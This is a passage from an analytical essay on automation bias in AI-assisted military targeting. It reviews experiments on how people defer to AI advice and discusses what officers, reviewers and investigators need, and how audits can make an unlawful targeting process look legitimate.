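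When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. It would not have fallen if they had ignored the robot, which had told them that it could make mistakes. A lifelike body made no difference in the first experiment, and in the second, conversational robots were only slightly more persuasive than one that displayed its verdict in a text box.

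Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. It was a memory test, participants did not need military experience, and the advice was random, whereas a fielded system would presumably do better than chance. The lack of feedback is the most realistic part. Participants never learned whether they had killed civilians, so they could not judge the robot by its results.

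Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to a military one. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail, and gave them seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

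People followed the advice more often when they believed its source was well tested. Among those with perfect practice scores, about 20 percent switched their answers after advice from a "tested" AI and 16 percent after advice from an "untested" one. This complicates the argument that commanders need only tested reliability, because an officer rarely sees the tests, only a statement that the system passed them. In this experiment, that statement had an effect even though nothing backed it up.

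How often people changed their answers on an AI's advice also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance was 20 percent for those with the least, peaked at 25 percent for those in between, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A brief introductory course could therefore leave officers more inclined to defer to AI than no course would, though the experiment compared different people and did not train anyone.

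In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted them, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent.

Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people accept an error. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it because the cadets were volunteers, had much higher practice scores, and took the test three years after the civilians.

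Cadets rejected correct advice in about 44 percent of the rounds where the advice contradicted their judgment, and civilians in about 45 percent. Both groups accepted wrong advice far less often. Some of this may be ordinary confidence in what they saw, not distrust of AI, but even a very reliable system saves few lives if officers ignore it.

Real disasters can be hard to classify as too much or too little trust in a system. Wood cites the Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner as a case involving overconfidence in the ship's combat system, while Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of people wrongly rejecting the system's output. The ship's tapes give some support to both interpretations, since the crew believed a stray identification code but disregarded a correct altitude reading.

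The aircraft task resembles target identification in its time pressure and subject, but in the easier rounds, which produced the cadets' results, participants could check each answer against a guide, which a target file seldom includes. They also chose their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas an analyst using Lavender or Maven usually sees the system's proposal first. Individual judgement may matter less in an army that orders its staff to follow the system. Kahn and colleagues think reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better-calibrated analysts would have made little difference.

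In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They put people in simulated combat scenes, designed with help from Australian military experts, and had them decide whether to shoot. Some saw labels from Athena AI, a commercial product that marks objects on a screen. The labels had no significant effect, good or bad, in simple scenes where people felt sure of what they saw. This fits Holbrook's results, in which participants who kept their answers had been more confident (66 out of 100) than those who changed them (49). The risk of over-reliance is probably greatest when an analyst can't judge the evidence herself, like the one in Airwars' story who accepted a machine translation from a dialect she didn't speak.

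### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Unlike those experiments, *Engaging with AI* (2025) gave people explanations to read, in a test of high-stakes decisions outside the military. Participants first received plain AI advice and then advice with additional support. The study measured whether they followed the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. Written and visual explanations each improved this slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. An army therefore shouldn't assume that adding a paragraph of explanation to each nomination will make its officers better at spotting bad ones, although the result doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

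Explanations can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Measures that push people to check the AI's advice independently work best.

High reliability can also lead to over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 999 correct nominations has had little practice at rejecting one. Better software would make fewer errors in total, but she might become less likely to catch those that remain.

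One inexpensive remedy is to have the analyst record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest testing a similar measure, a period of deliberation before the AI gives its recommendation. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which making people think harder reduced over-reliance. Recording the first judgement would also help auditors. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the advice. Without a record of that decision, an auditor looking at 400 approvals can't tell whether the analyst agreed with the software or deferred to it. Keeping these records would take time on every file, so an army might do it only for a random sample and for targets near civilians.

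### What the officer, the reviewer and the investigator need

An officer at the screen has minutes to decide about one target. She needs evidence she can check without the model, such as a recent photograph and the source of the building's label. She should also know how often the software errs on similar targets in similar conditions, and where it is known to fail. A description of the model's internal workings would mostly use up her time. A short reason can still help if it makes a claim she can test. If the software reports "crates by the north wall," she knows where to look, and if there are no crates, she has found a problem whether or not the stated reason is what produced the score. She should treat such a reason as a lead, not as a justification for the strike.

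A reviewer who decides whether to field the system has weeks or months, and can run it as often as she likes. She needs test results above all, but explanations can help her decide which tests to run. If a heat map highlights the ground around a vehicle, for example, she can test the classifier on different ground. She may reasonably accept an opaque model for a narrow job, such as Wood's example of the AI pilots that outperformed people in a simulated dogfighting competition. Nobody could fully explain their manoeuvres, but there are few opportunities to mistake a civilian for a target in a fight between two jets. She should be much less willing to accept the same opacity in software that ranks people in a city.

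The overall error rate is nearly useless to an investigator. Knowing that the system is right 999 times in 1,000 doesn't explain to a man why a missile destroyed his house. The investigator needs the log and a working copy of the model, so that she can change the inputs and find out what produced the nomination. She also needs to know what the officer saw and what the reviewer tested, because either of them, or neither, might be to blame for a faulty nomination. Wood's support for explanations in troubleshooting also applies here, since an error is easier to prevent the next time if its cause is known.

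A commander can therefore be right not to demand an explanation before a strike, even if her army was wrong to buy a system that nobody can investigate afterwards. The argument from tested reliability covers only what she needs to foresee a weapon's effects, not what others need to judge her or the people who gave her the weapon.

### Good records of an unlawful process

Giving all three people what they need could make an unlawful process seem acceptable. Wood warns that explainability might become a "check box" that makes a system seem fit for use when nobody can handle it responsibly, and a readable record could mislead in the same way. For example, an army's rules might treat every employee of an enemy-run ministry as a combatant. For each nomination, the log would contain the employment record, the rule, the name of the approving officer and proof that she spent ten minutes on the file.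 An auditor who compared the log with the rules would find no violations. The army could then announce that the system had passed an independent audit and keep killing the ministry's civilian staff.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Wood argues the point without measuring it, and the developers of the British energy calculator only had the impression that its open-source label discouraged scrutiny. The nearest experimental evidence is Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people gave more weight to advice from a source described as well tested, even though the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A minister may well react the same way to the word "audited".

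Keeping no record would be worse. The clerks would still die, but the rule used to target them might exist only in habits and phone calls. With a record, a prosecutor could use the written rule as evidence against whoever signed it and the log to identify the people killed under it.

The auditor's instructions are a bigger problem than the record. If the army asks her only whether officers followed its rules, she can truthfully say yes. The army should also ask her whether the rules are lawful, and she should be free to conclude that it must stop using the system. If the army refuses, her report should state on its first page that she did not examine whether the rules are lawful, so that the spokesman can't easily present a check on paperwork as approval of the killings.
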